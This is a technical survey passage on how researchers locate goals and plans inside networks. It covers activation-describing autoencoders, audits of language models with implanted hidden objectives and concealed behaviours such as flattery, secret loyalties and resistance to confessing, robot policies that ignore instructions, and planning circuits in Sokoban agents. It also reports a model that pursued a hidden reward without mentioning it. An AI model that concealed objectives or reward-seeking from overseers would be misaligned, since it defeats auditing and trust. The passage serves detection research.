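A newer method produces a written description of an activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two copies of a language model. One copy turns an activation $h$ into a short text $z$, and the other, $R$, tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training minimises the error

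$$\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2,$$

so the text should retain whatever the second copy needs. The method captured 60% to 80% of the variation in activations. The texts often contain false details, so the researchers trust recurring themes more than individual claims.

They gave the method to an AI agent tasked with auditing Marks and colleagues' model. The agent could identify the objective without access to the training data, which the researchers had not reliably achieved with earlier tools. Sparse autoencoders trained on generic text did not reliably help.

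This doesn't establish that the activations contained the objective. The copy that writes the descriptions started out as the audited model, so it had also learned about the Oxford study and might have mentioned reward-model bias because of its own weights rather than the activations. Applying the same copy to activations from a model that never trained on the documents would help distinguish these possibilities. The descriptions did vary with the layer. Those of a layer just before the middle mentioned reward models, while those of a later layer mentioned only particular biases.

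Another experiment used the descriptions to edit what a model treated as rewarding. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but included a line of code in the system prompt that gave a reward for even numbers. The model almost always answered with an even number and never mentioned the reward. They took the description of the activation at the end of that line, changed "reward" to "penalty", and converted both versions back into activations. Adding the difference between the two activations at that one position made odd answers much more common. Adding a random vector had less effect.

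This resembles the edit to the cheese channels. In both cases the network received the relevant fact in its input, as a picture of cheese or a line of code, and the edit replaced that fact with another. Neither edit shows where the network stores its tendency to go to cheese or to seek reward. The number task has one advantage, which is that the edited text mentioned only penalties, not odd numbers, so the model still had to work out which answer to give.

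### How easily auditors find an implanted aim

Narrow fine-tuning can leave traces that are unusually easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared 33 fine-tuned models with their originals. Each model read the first few tokens of random web text, which had nothing to do with its fine-tuning, and the researchers averaged the difference in activations:

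$$\bar{\delta} = \overline{h^{\text{fine-tuned}} - h^{\text{original}}}.$$

They converted this difference into related words and used it as a steering vector. For a model that had learned false facts about baking, the words included "Culinary", and steering made it answer a request for a joke with something like a cake recipe. An AI agent given these results was more than twice as good at identifying the broad aim of the fine-tuning as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying details.

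The suspected cause is overfitting. Every training example was about the same subject, so the models learned to favour that subject everywhere. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the effect. The difference therefore shows what the training examples had in common, which may or may not be a goal. A goal that a model learned during broad training could be much harder to detect.

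*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of problem on 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery and secret political loyalties. An AI investigator that could only chat with a model identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. Its best tool, which used another model to write many varied openings for the target model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that used activations helped with some models that had learned their behaviour from documents, raising success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. They made almost no difference for models that had learned from example conversations, and often lowered success when the models had stronger training against confessing.

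There is also a parallel to Bush's weight grafting. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* subtracted the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and kept only the strongest component of each matrix:

$$W^{\text{fine-tuned}} - W^{\text{original}} \approx \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top.$$

Here $u_1$ and $v_1$ are single directions, and $\sigma_1$ is the size of the change. This change was enough to isolate hidden behaviours in the AuditBench models. As in Craftax, the fine-tuning method encouraged this result because it let each weight matrix change in only a limited number of directions. Both results show that a small change in weights can redirect a network, but either could occur without the network having a separate place for its goal.

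### Language models trained in a maze

Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *How's it going?*, used reinforcement learning to train several language models on a task closer to those of the game agents, moving through mazes made of emoji. The models received a reward for reaching one emoji, such as a ruler, and a punishment for reaching another, such as a card index. Receipts marked the neutral path. The researchers chose emoji without strong emotional associations and got the same effects after swapping which emoji they rewarded. The ICML version of the paper is titled *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*.

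For each kind of tile, they averaged the model's activations when its move led there. With $a_G$ for the rewarded tile, $a_M$ for the punished tile and $a_P$ for the path, the vectors were

$$v_G = a_G - \tfrac{1}{2}(a_M + a_P), \qquad v_M = a_M - \tfrac{1}{2}(a_G + a_P).$$

Adding the punishment vector to a model's activations during tasks unrelated to mazes made it describe itself more negatively, doubt its answers, refuse more requests and repeatedly go back over its reasoning. The reward vector did roughly the opposite. According to Han's summary of *How's it going?*, the activations also pointed more towards the reward vector when a model answered maths and general-knowledge questions correctly. This held among answers given with similar confidence, so confidence alone did not explain it.

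The vectors had the same effects on models that had never trained in the maze, including models with only text pretraining. Han and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning uses an existing "functional welfare axis", a representation of how well things are going relative to the model's goals. They make no claim about whether models experience anything. Reward may not be essential, because the effects largely persisted when they trained the models on correct moves instead.

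The paper also reports that the two vectors point in nearly opposite directions, partly because of how they are defined. If the three averages were equally far apart, with nothing special about reward and punishment, the formulas would give a cosine of −0.5. *functional-wellbeing*, an independent replication by davidafrica, found −0.54 for one Qwen3 model, which is hardly different from −0.5. A larger Qwen3 model went from +0.15 early in its maze training to −0.86, which is much stronger evidence. A Llama model that never mastered the maze ended at +0.09. Han also subtracted only the path average from each of the other two. Equal distances would then give +0.5, but the vectors still pointed in opposite directions.

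An estimate of how well things are going is different from a goal. When asked, Han said he did not think the trained models liked the rewarded emoji outside the maze, but he had not studied this rigorously. In a game agent, the closest counterpart to such an estimate is probably the CoinRun network's estimate of its chance of success, rather than the cheese channels. The CoinRun estimate fell when a buzzsaw came into view.

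### Whether the tasks explain the difference

The results from agents and language models differ in what researchers found and in how far they tested it:

| System | Finding | Was the information in the input? | Effect of editing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze network | Position of the cheese | Yes, in the image | Agent often goes to the new position |
| Craftax agent | Weights tied to particular goals | The scene usually makes the goal clear | Editing activations fails, copying weights works |
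| VPT | Attacks on a villager under leaves | Not applicable | Not tested |
| Language models with persona vectors | Traits | Prompts name the trait when researchers extract the vector | Trait becomes stronger or weaker |
| Language model with a hidden objective | A feature shared by many biases | No, the model learned it in training | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in the number task | Which answers bring a reward | Yes, in the system prompt | More odd answers |
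| Language models trained in a maze | How well things are going | Not directly | Changes in mood, confidence and refusals |

Much of the difference in how game agents and language models represent goals comes from their tasks. A maze has a visible target in a definite place, whereas most chatbot requests don't. Language models can represent locations when a task calls for them. When researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B a maze as text, they could decode the approximate position of the maze's goal.

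But the tasks can't explain why traits appear in language models before anyone has given them a task. Text from millions of people contains cruel, polite and funny characters, and a model has to tell them apart to predict what each will write next. The maze network was trained on a single game and had no such characters to imitate, so its training would be unlikely to produce anything like a persona vector in any maze.

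VPT could help separate the influence of vision from that of the training data. It learned from videos of many different players, some presumably more careful, aggressive or fond of building than others. Researchers could average its activations separately over recordings of cautious and reckless players, then subtract the reckless average from the cautious one. If adding the difference to VPT's activations made it more cautious in new situations, a model trained on images would have something close to a persona vector.

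The choice of method also matters. Mini and colleagues looked for channels that follow an object across a grid, which could never reveal a trait. Han and colleagues averaged over many positions in many mazes, which removes most information about where the target was. Applying both methods to both kinds of network in the same mazes would show how much of the difference remains.

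## Whether robot policies act on the instruction or on the scene

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) allow a nearly controlled comparison between a model that answers questions about images and one that acts on them, because a VLA is made by training a pretrained vision-language model to control a robot. If the model can link the words of an instruction to objects in an image before robot training but not afterwards, the training is the likely cause.

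An instruction such as "put the wine bottle on the cabinet" should determine which object the arm picks up, and the camera image should determine where the arm reaches. In the training demonstrations, however, a scene often appears with only one task, and an object is often in the same place. A policy could therefore do well by recognising the scene and ignoring the instruction. It could also learn one movement for each instruction and hardly use the image to locate the object.

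### Removing or changing the instruction

Grant and colleagues compared how often VLAs succeeded with and without an instruction on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. The ten tasks in its Goal suite share one scene, so only the instruction distinguishes them. In its Object suite, the scene usually reveals the task.

| Model | Goal, with instruction | Goal, without | Object, with instruction | Object, without |
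|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 92.6% | 5.8% | 91.0% | 31.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 98% | 12% | 100% | 96% |
| X-VLA | 94% | 10% | 100% | 60% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 97% | 0% | 93% | 70% |

Grant and colleagues conclude that four of their five VLAs rely more on vision than on the instruction when the scene alone reveals the task. This fits OpenVLA-OFT well but π0.5 less well, since π0.5 lost about two thirds of its success on the Object suite. The exception is SmolVLA, which fell from 89.2% to zero on that suite. But a version of SmolVLA trained on MetaWorld, another simulated benchmark, fell only from 85% to 82% on easy tasks, so the training data matter as well as the architecture. Similarly, *LangForce* (2026) reports that a policy trained without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of attempts on 24 tasks, compared with 47.8% for a policy trained with them.

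The models do encode the instruction, as the probe with over 99% accuracy showed. Grant and colleagues take this as a sign that the link between words and objects is intact. But the probe only has to distinguish between prompts, such as an empty one and a negated one, which doesn't require finding anything in the image. When the researchers told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 runs.

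An empty prompt is also unlike anything in the demonstrations, so it may cause failures just because it is unfamiliar. A better test is to give a different instruction that makes sense in the same scene. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with six VLAs in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*. SmolVLA, OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA still went where the scene's original task would have taken them. SmolVLA may therefore need an instruction to work but not follow the one it is given. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) found the same fallback to the scene's familiar task.

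Other models respond to a word without using the image. In *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), GR00T N1.6 had to choose between two targets. It chose correctly 100% of the time when the instruction gave a position, but 5% when it described the object. Guessing would have scored 50%, so the model was systematically wrong. It had learned to respond to "red" with a particular movement, such as moving down, wherever the red object was.

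Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, looked for the effect of language inside π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They took 10,000 steps from recorded demonstrations and changed the instructions in five ways: substituting synonyms, using more general words, reversing directions, naming objects absent from the scene, or deleting the text. They restored the original activations one layer at a time and measured how the error in the predicted movement changed. Reversing "left" and "right" or deleting the instruction had a large effect. Naming an absent object had little effect, and in GR00T N1.7 it mattered about as much as using a synonym.

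For π0.5, these results come mostly from a fast gradient-based estimate, which hardly correlated with actual patching (0.09, compared with 0.95 for GR00T) and had the wrong sign for reversed directions. The experiment also measured every error against the original demonstration, so a policy that correctly followed a reversed instruction would score badly. It therefore shows that instructions affect the movement, but not that the models follow them. This is compatible with the results of Grant and colleagues, because an instruction can change a movement without determining whether the task succeeds.

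### Activations from one task in the scene of another

Grant and colleagues also tested what the activations behind a movement represent. In a test they call injection, they patched activations at layers 16 and 17 of π0.5's action expert from a run of task A into a run with task B's scene and instruction. They argue that the policy should look for the cup in the new scene if these activations represented a concept such as "pick up the cup", whereas the arm should repeat its path from task A if they represented a movement.

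To measure this, they compared each action $a_t$ with the actions from normal runs of both tasks:

$$\Delta_t = \cos(a_t, a_t^A) - \cos(a_t, a_t^B).$$

If an action has a cosine of 0.9 with task A and 0.3 with task B, $\Delta_t$ is 0.6 and the step counts as an override. If the cosines are 0.90 and 0.88, the two tasks require nearly the same movement, so the step is weak evidence of which one the arm is following. The main measure is the share of steps whose action is closer to task A, excluding near-ties where $\Delta_t$ is between −0.05 and 0.05.

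| Model | Override rate, near-ties excluded | Override rate, near-ties included | Success at task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 77.9% | 5.0% |
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 39.5% | 0.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |

Near-ties make up 0.3% of steps for π0.5 but 60% for X-VLA, which is why X-VLA's rate falls so far when they are included. GR00T's 6.7% is based on the direction the gripper moved instead of the action itself, so it isn't directly comparable with the other figures. The language-free control, a two-armed policy called ACT, is no help in interpreting the results because the injection had no effect on its actions.

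The figures for SmolVLA and GR00T are averages of very different results. SmolVLA's override rate was 78.6% when the researchers injected activations into its action expert and 25.6% when they injected them into its vision-language model. The 78.6% figure is the one to compare with π0.5's 99.6%. GR00T's rate ranged from 85.6% on the Goal suite to 33.3% on long tasks.

Success at task B is not good evidence of an override, because almost any large disturbance can make a robot fail. Grant and colleagues therefore also injected random vectors of the same size into π0.5. The override rate was 45.5%, close to the 50% expected by chance, so the effect in π0.5 depends on what the injected activations contain, not just on their size.

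### Blocks released at the recorded position

The researchers repeated the experiment on a physical arm, a UR10e, with a version of π0.5 trained on seven tabletop tasks. When they injected activations from a block-stacking task, the arm stacked blocks in 26 of 26 trials, although the instruction was to put a soft toy in a bowl. With the two tasks swapped, it completed the toy task in 18 of 26 trials. In the other eight, it reached for the toy but failed to grasp it. Without injection, the arm never did the wrong task, and with random vectors it did so once in 48 trials.

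The researchers then moved the object 10 to 15 cm from where it had been during the recording. In all 50 trials, the arm still gripped and released at the recorded positions. It picked up another block if one stood in the old place, and otherwise closed its gripper on empty air. When two blocks had swapped places, it stacked them smoothly in the wrong order.

Grant and colleagues conclude that the activations carry a "coordinate-bound motor program", a movement tied to positions in the workspace, rather than a concept of the task. They acknowledge that the positions might be relative to the scene instead. They could test this in simulation by shifting the whole world, including the robot, but have not done so.

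### Why an injected movement repeats itself

For π0.5, there is a simpler explanation. Its action expert has 18 layers, numbered from 0, so layers 16 and 17 are the last two. Almost nothing happens after them except the conversion of activations into movements. The action expert refines its random noise $\varepsilon$ by adding small corrections $v_k$:

$$a = \varepsilon + \delta\sum_k v_k.$$

Here $\delta$ is the size of each step. If the injection replaces every correction with the one from task A, the result is

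$$a^{\text{injected}} = \varepsilon_B + \delta\sum_k v_k^A = a^A + (\varepsilon_B - \varepsilon_A).$$

The scene and instruction of task B no longer appear in the formula. Grant and colleagues state this result when explaining why they reused the original noise on the physical arm. They also confirmed in simulation that the same noise reproduces the recorded action exactly.

The injection therefore works like playing back a recording. Even a policy with a perfect concept of a cup would reach for the cup's old position, because the injection prevents it from using the new image. Similarly, a language model would reproduce another text if researchers replaced its last-layer activations before each word with those from that text. The 99.6% figure and the 50 trials with displaced objects show that playback works, but not whether earlier layers encode a concept or a movement. On the physical arm,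 the policy went to the displaced object when the researchers gave it the same task without injection.

This argument holds exactly only for π0.5 with full replacement. When the researchers mixed recorded and current activations in equal parts, 34 of 35 episodes still resembled task A, even though the current scene could now affect the movement. When recorded activations made up a quarter of the mix, only 4 did. For OpenVLA-OFT, the researchers injected activations at several depths, and the arm still completed task B in 19.7% of episodes on the Object suite.

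The override rate can be high even if the arm doesn't follow the old path. When the researchers shuffled the recorded steps, the rate was still 87%, compared with 100% in the original order. Comparing whole paths gives more convincing evidence. In 87% of 338 episodes, the arm's path was closer to its path in task A than to its path in task B, although the share was only 46% on long tasks.

Grant and colleagues also checked whether a lack of fine-tuning data could explain the result. They trained π0.5 on 10%, 30% and 100% of the demonstrations, and each time the policy followed the injected movement in all 54 episodes. But playback would give this result with any amount of data. Their test also varied the number of demonstrations without adding new kinds of scene.

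Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, give evidence that π0.5 does not move to fixed coordinates in normal operation. When they moved a target by 10 cm, π0.5 could follow it. When they swapped the target with another object, it often went to the object now in the target's old place. They then swapped the objects and also shifted the one in the target's old place. In all nine trials, π0.5 followed the shifted object, which was the wrong one. It used the camera to guide its hand but chose its target by approximate location.

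### Selecting a goal and producing a movement

When activations are injected earlier, the rest of the network can still respond to the scene. In SmolVLA, injection into the action expert often sent the arm to the wrong place, while injection into the vision-language model usually made it stall. Grant and colleagues conclude that the vision-language model selects the goal and the action expert generates the movement. The stalling alone is weak evidence for this, because replacing the goal should make the arm move towards the new goal.

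Better evidence comes from experiments that replaced the instruction with filler words, then gave the filler the activations that the real instruction had produced in the vision-language model. π0.5 completed the chosen task in 137 of 150 runs, compared with 139 with the real instruction and 12 with filler alone. Adding a single direction at one early layer produced 113 successes, while a random direction produced 6. Similar edits worked in SmolVLA, X-VLA and GR00T, but not in OpenVLA-OFT.

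These edits don't replay a movement, because the action expert still produces the movement from the current image. But the activations came from the same scene, so they could represent either an object or its location.

Li (2025), in *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions*, separated the instruction's effect from the scene's in π0, the predecessor of π0.5. Li averaged the activations at the instruction's tokens over 20 demonstrations of each task. Adding this average to a blank prompt's activations restored most of the policy's success, for example raising it from 28% to 94% on the Object suite.

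He then combined tasks. π0 could put cream cheese in a bowl and put the bowl on a cabinet, but it usually failed to put the cream cheese on the cabinet. With $T_1$ and $T_2$ for the averages of two tasks, his method changes the activations during a run to

$$h' = h + (1 - 2\alpha)(T_1 - T_2),$$

where $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1. The change favours the first task at the start, disappears halfway through and then favours the second. On 20 new combinations, success rose from 9% to 83%. Simply switching from one written instruction to the other halfway through gave 69%, so much of the gain came from giving π0 two familiar tasks in sequence.

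The skills were reusable, but they depended on location. In one task, Li put orange juice where a wine bottle had stood during training and moved the bottle elsewhere within reach. When Li used the activations and word embeddings for picking up the bottle, the arm went to the bottle's old location and picked up the juice. The method succeeded 85% of the time on four tasks of this kind. π0 apparently linked the words "wine bottle" to the bottle's usual location, whatever object stood there.

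### Attending to an object but reaching for its old place

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the policies could no longer find a named object, or could find it but did not act on it. They measured attention from the object's name to the image before and after moving the object. This attention followed the object in PaliGemma, from which π0 and π0.5 both started, and in π0.5, where the share going to a moved wine bottle rose from 0% to 30%. In π0, it did not follow the bottle.

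The difference arose during training on robot data, before either policy trained on LIBERO. Learning to act can therefore weaken the link between words and objects, though not necessarily.

Even so, π0.5 reached the moved object in only 42 of 200 episodes. It usually went to the object's old place. In a stricter count, which excludes reaches that another learned movement could explain, it reached the object in 29 episodes. Zhang and colleagues then blocked two routes by which the instruction can affect the movement:

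- On the image route, parts of the image gather information from the instruction, and the action expert then reads the image. Blocking this reduced the 29 successful reaches to 0.
- On the direct route, the action expert reads the instruction itself. Blocking this increased them to 64.

The policy used its knowledge of where the object was, but the direct route often pulled the arm back to the object's usual place. When the object was in its usual place, blocking the direct route did almost no harm, and 199 of 200 reaches succeeded. A test in familiar scenes would not have revealed the conflict. In a larger test, strengthening the image route and suppressing the direct one during a run raised the success rate from 22.0% to 52.6% without further training.

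This complicates the division of labour that Grant and colleagues propose, because the action expert gets information about the target directly from the instruction as well as carrying out a goal chosen elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues' policies picked up the wrong object although a probe could decode the right one. These policies might contain a similar conflict, but decoding alone can't show this.

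### Patching a task into a different prompt

In language models, patched activations often do combine with the new context. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (2025), Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues gave Llama-70B two prompts, one with a list of objects and a request to find the fruit, the other with a different list and a request to find the vehicle. They copied the query vectors of selected attention heads from the first prompt into the second, and the model then chose the fruit from the second list in 86.3% of cases. No item appeared in both lists, so the vectors must have carried something like "is a fruit" rather than the original answer.

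The same heads also worked 83.6% of the time for finding people by profession, but only 4.1% of the time for rhymes. They had little effect when the question came before the list, because the model could then mark the matching items as it processed them, before the query was changed.

Other experiments have transferred a task without its instructions or examples. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) patched activations from prompts with several examples into prompts without any, which restored the task. In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), transferring activations from a prompt with ten examples of an abstract pattern to a prompt with one example raised accuracy from 17% to 88%. Both prompts contained that one example, so this is weaker evidence of transfer to new content than the result with separate lists.

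Language models don't always recombine what researchers patch in. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) found that patching between differently worded prompts recovered only 10% to 30% of correct answers on average, with large differences between tasks. *Task Schema and Binding* (2025) separately tests whether a patch can transfer a specific answer, by patching from a prompt that pairs Tim with basketball into one that pairs him with tennis.

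Llama's 86.3% and π0.5's 99.6% come from very different interventions. Sen Sharma and colleagues changed how the model searched and left the new list intact, while Grant and colleagues overwrote the final stages of the computation. Li's orange juice test is a fairer comparison with the Llama result because it changed the task and left the camera image intact. Llama found the item that fitted the description in a new list, but π0 went to a familiar place.

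### How varied demonstrations change the result

π0's preference for familiar places probably comes from its demonstrations. If an instruction always appears with nearly the same movement, a policy can reproduce the demonstrations by looking up the movement:

$$\pi(a \mid s, \ell) = \pi(a \mid k(\ell)),$$

where $s$ is the scene, $\ell$ the instruction and $k(\ell)$ the most similar instruction from training. Training doesn't penalise this shortcut, because a policy that finds the object in the image would make the same movements. More demonstrations of the same kind wouldn't help.

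Chen and colleagues tested this on a physical arm, training each policy on 400 demonstrations. A policy trained on a single layout succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with objects in new positions. Success rose to 30 trials when the demonstrations covered four layouts that required different movements for the same instruction, and to 35 when matching pairs of demonstrations were also trained on together. The robot and camera stayed the same, so the original failures can't have been caused by limits on what the robot could see or do.

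Llama's training text contains the word "fruit" in many contexts with different answers, so memorizing one answer would not have worked. Repeating Li's experiment on a policy trained with varied layouts would show whether its activations for "wine bottle" also lead the arm to the bottle in a new scene.

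## Planning in networks that play Sokoban and chess

Sokoban and chess are hard to play well by repeating familiar moves, because the value of a move depends on what follows. One careless push in Sokoban can make a level unsolvable many moves before the failure becomes obvious, and giving up a knight in chess makes sense only if the next few moves win something better. Networks that play these games provide some of the most detailed evidence of latent planning, meaning planning inside the activations without a written plan.

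### Three conditions for planning

In reinforcement learning, planning usually means that a program consults a model of its environment. The game-playing program MuZero, for example, has a learned model that predicts the results of moves and a hand-written search procedure that compares them. The DRC network has no such parts. Bush and colleagues therefore use a definition that doesn't depend on how a system is built. On their definition, an agent plans if it

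1. forms plans, which are sequences of possible future actions,
2. evaluates these plans by predicting their consequences, and
3. lets the plans influence what it does.

A network could meet the first condition without the second by representing its own habits. For example, its activations might predict that it will go left three times only because it always goes left in such places. A network could also fail the third condition by forming and evaluating a plan that has no effect on its output.

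Behaviour alone can't show whether a network meets all three criteria. For example, the DRC solves more Sokoban levels when it has to stand still for a few steps at the start. It could be using the extra steps to plan, but a network without plans might also need several steps for its activations to stabilise.

### The DRC network

Bush and colleagues trained their agent on boards with four boxes and four targets. It received 1 point for each box it pushed onto a target and 10 for completing the level. It lost 1 point for each box it pushed off a target and 0.01 for every step. After training, it solved 97.3% of new levels of ordinary difficulty.

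The network first encodes the board. Three recurrent layers then process it, each of which stores 32 numbers for every square. The network runs through all three layers three times before it chooses an action. These rounds are called ticks:

$$s_{t,0} = s_{t-1}, \qquad s_{t,n} = f(i_t, s_{t,n-1}) \quad \text{for } n = 1, 2, 3.$$

Here $i_t$ is the encoded board at step $t$, and $s_{t,n}$ is the state of the three layers after tick $n$. The state after the third tick carries over to the next step, so the network can continue an unfinished computation while the agent moves. The network's filters cover 3×3 squares, so detailed information travels only one square each time a layer runs. A separate connection spreads a summary of the whole board to every square.

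### Reading one square of a plan

Bush and colleagues guessed that the network would store its plan square by square. They trained one set of probes to predict which way the agent would next step onto a square, and another to predict which way it would next push a box off that square. Each probe has five possible outputs: up, down, left, right and never.

Each of the five answers $k$ has its own 32 weights $w_k$, for a total of 160. The score for answer $k$ at a square is $l_k = w_k^\top g$, where $g$ is the vector of the square's 32 activations.

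To edit the plan, the researchers used the weights for the answer they wanted as a steering vector. Adding $w_{\text{down}}$ to $g$ changes every score $l_k$ by $w_k^\top w_{\text{down}}$. With invented numbers, the edit might look like this:

| Answer | Score before | Change | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Down | 1 | +6 | 7 |
| Left | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| Right | 4 | −1 | 3 |
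| Never | 0 | −2 | −2 |

The probe's prediction changes from "right" to "down", but the agent might still push the box right.

The probes' F1 score for box pushes, averaged over the five answers, was about 0.93 at the second layer, compared with 0.25 for a baseline probe on the raw board. That baseline is too easy to beat, because it receives only the contents of a single square and has no information about where the walls and targets are. A baseline that received the surrounding 3×3 squares reached 0.52, while a probe of the same size on the activations reached 0.95, so most of the information comes from the network's own computation.

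The researchers also tested whether the network stores its plan as a timetable, with entries such as "go left in three steps". Probes that read a whole layer, using 10,240 weights, beat their baseline by only a small margin. The plan apparently resembles a set of routes drawn on the board more than a timetable.

### Making the agent take the long way round

To test whether the agent uses these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. Depending on the level, the agent had to reach another part of the board or push a box to a target. Without intervention, it took the short route.

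The researchers added the vector for "never" to the squares of the short route at every step, and added a direction vector at the start of the long route until the agent had followed it. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used vectors of similar size from probes with random weights. Each figure covers 200 levels, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs, and averages the results of five probes.

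| Layer | Agent's route, trained probes | Agent's route, random probes | Box's route, trained probes | Box's route, random probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random probes did surprisingly well on the agent's route, and their results varied widely, with standard deviations above 30 percentage points. Perhaps some random vectors happened to make the short route look blocked. The result for boxes at layer 3 is more convincing, because random vectors hardly ever worked there.

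These rates are much higher than the 7.1% that Taufeeque and colleagues achieved for the agent's own direction, probably because these edits covered a whole route instead of a single square. The special levels also guaranteed that the new route would work.

### Do the plans get better with time?

The second condition, evaluation, is harder to test. Bush and colleagues drew the decoded plans at successive ticks and found cases that look like evaluation. In one level, the agent first planned to push a box down a corridor where it would have blocked the way to another box. Within a few ticks, the plan changed to a longer route. In other levels, the agent first planned to push two boxes to the same target, then redirected one of them. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, a new route appeared, but when they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the plan sometimes stayed the same.

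Routes even formed on boards without an agent, where nothing could carry out a plan. This suggests the network connects boxes to targets whenever it detects them. All these examples come from handmade levels that the researchers selected, so they don't show how often the network revises a plan.

A further experiment gives numbers. The researchers built levels with a corridor that had a target at its entrance and another box and target at its far end. The agent started beside a box that it could push onto the entrance target at once, but this would seal the corridor. They then made the agent stand still for between zero and five steps before it could move. To solve at least half the levels, it needed the following number of these thinking steps:

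| Length of corridor | Thinking steps needed |
|---|---|
| 2 squares | 0 |
| 6 squares | 1 |
| 10 squares | 2 |
| 14 squares | 3 |

The agent needed one more step for every four squares of corridor. In the longest corridors, the decoded plans grew backwards from the far end during these steps. When they reached the entrance, the plan to push the box onto the entrance target disappeared. Some delay is inevitable in a network that passes information between neighbouring squares, so the timing alone is weak evidence of search. The change of plan at the entrance is stronger evidence, because it means the agent dropped an attractive first move because of a distant consequence.

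Thinking steps also improved plans in ordinary levels. Across 1,000 episodes, the decoded routes matched the agent's later behaviour increasingly closely during 15 extra ticks. Saved versions of the network from early in training showed that it began to benefit from extra time as its plans became decodable. Many abilities improve at that stage of training, so this correlation does not establish that the plans cause the benefit.

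A version of the DRC with nine layers and only one tick per step also had decodable plans that improved with time, and it solved 5.3% more medium-difficulty levels after five thinking steps. Bush and colleagues also report preliminary results for a convolutional network with no recurrence. Probes for box movements improved up to about layer 10, and probes for the agent's movements improved up to about layer 16. The network may therefore compute where the boxes should go before computing how the agent should move them. Depth in this network seems to serve some of the same function as repeated ticks in the DRC.

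### Path channels

Probes show that a plan exists but not how the network makes it. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* traces that computation through the weights of a DRC trained on the pixel version of Sokoban. The researchers inspected all 96 channels of its three layers by hand and found that 59, which they call path channels, hold parts of the plan. In a "box down" channel, for example, a high value at a square means that a box on that square will be pushed down.

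Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover moves further ahead, so the network can plan two different pushes from the same square. If one box will go right from a square and another will later go down from it, a long-term channel stores the second push until the first is finished.

To test their labels, the researchers erased what a channel had stored from the previous step but let the network recompute its value from the current image. Doing this to the 59 path channels reduced the solve rate on medium-difficulty levels by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. The number of channels does not explain the gap, because erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced the solve rate by 41.3%.

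Editing path channels directly also worked better than editing with probes. For box movements, it changed the agent's next action as intended in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for the earlier probes. For the agent's own movements, the rates were 53.2% and 20.7%. The researchers attribute the difference to probes also giving weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. Part of the earlier failure to redirect the agent was therefore due to the probes. Editing the channels that hold the next action worked 99.7% of the time, but these channels lie just before the output, so this result is only weak evidence about planning.

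### How the network extends a path

The weights between path channels show how a route grows. Let $r(x,y)$ be the activation for pushing a box right from a square, and $d(x,y)$ the activation for pushing it down, with $x$ increasing to the right and $y$ increasing downwards. Leaving out the gates of the recurrent layers, the update for $r$ has roughly this form:

$$r_{\text{new}}(x,y) = a\,r(x-1,y) + b\,r(x+1,y) + c\,d(x,y-1) - e\,d(x,y) - q(x,y).$$

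- The term with $a$ extends a path forwards. If a box will move right from the square on the left, it will arrive here and may continue right.
- The term with $b$ extends a path backwards. If a push from the square on the right leads to a target, a push from here leads towards it too.
- The term with $c$ allows a turn, because a box pushed down from the square above arrives here and may then go right. The weights for turns are smaller than those for straight lines, so paths go straight unless something stops them.
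- The term with $e$ makes different directions compete for the same square.
- The last term, $q$, is positive where walls and other obstacles make a push impossible.

The network starts paths next to boxes and targets, then extends them from both ends. Suppose a box has to move right six times to reach a target. The first and last pushes are active at the start. If each update adds one square at each end, two updates complete the path, while starting only from the box would take five.

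Negative activations remove bad paths. When a path runs into a wall, the activation there becomes negative, and the same weights that extended the path carry the negative value back along it. This weakens the path until another branch can replace it. When researchers forced the negative values near a wall to be positive in one large level, the plan went through the wall. Across 512 levels, similar edits stopped a path from fading in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. Competition between directions also produces negative values in the short-term channels, which may explain their lower rate.

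The researchers tested this competition in a level with two equally short routes. Normally, a small early advantage for one route grew until the other disappeared. When they removed the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active.

These parts amount to a partial model of Sokoban's rules, even though nobody trained the network to predict the next board. The weights encode where a box goes after a push, and the negative values mark impossible pushes. However, the network evaluates routes without keeping a running total of their steps. The researchers gave it two partly completed routes, one 13 squares long and the other seven. When each was missing two squares, it chose the longer one. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. It normally chooses short routes because they are usually complete first.

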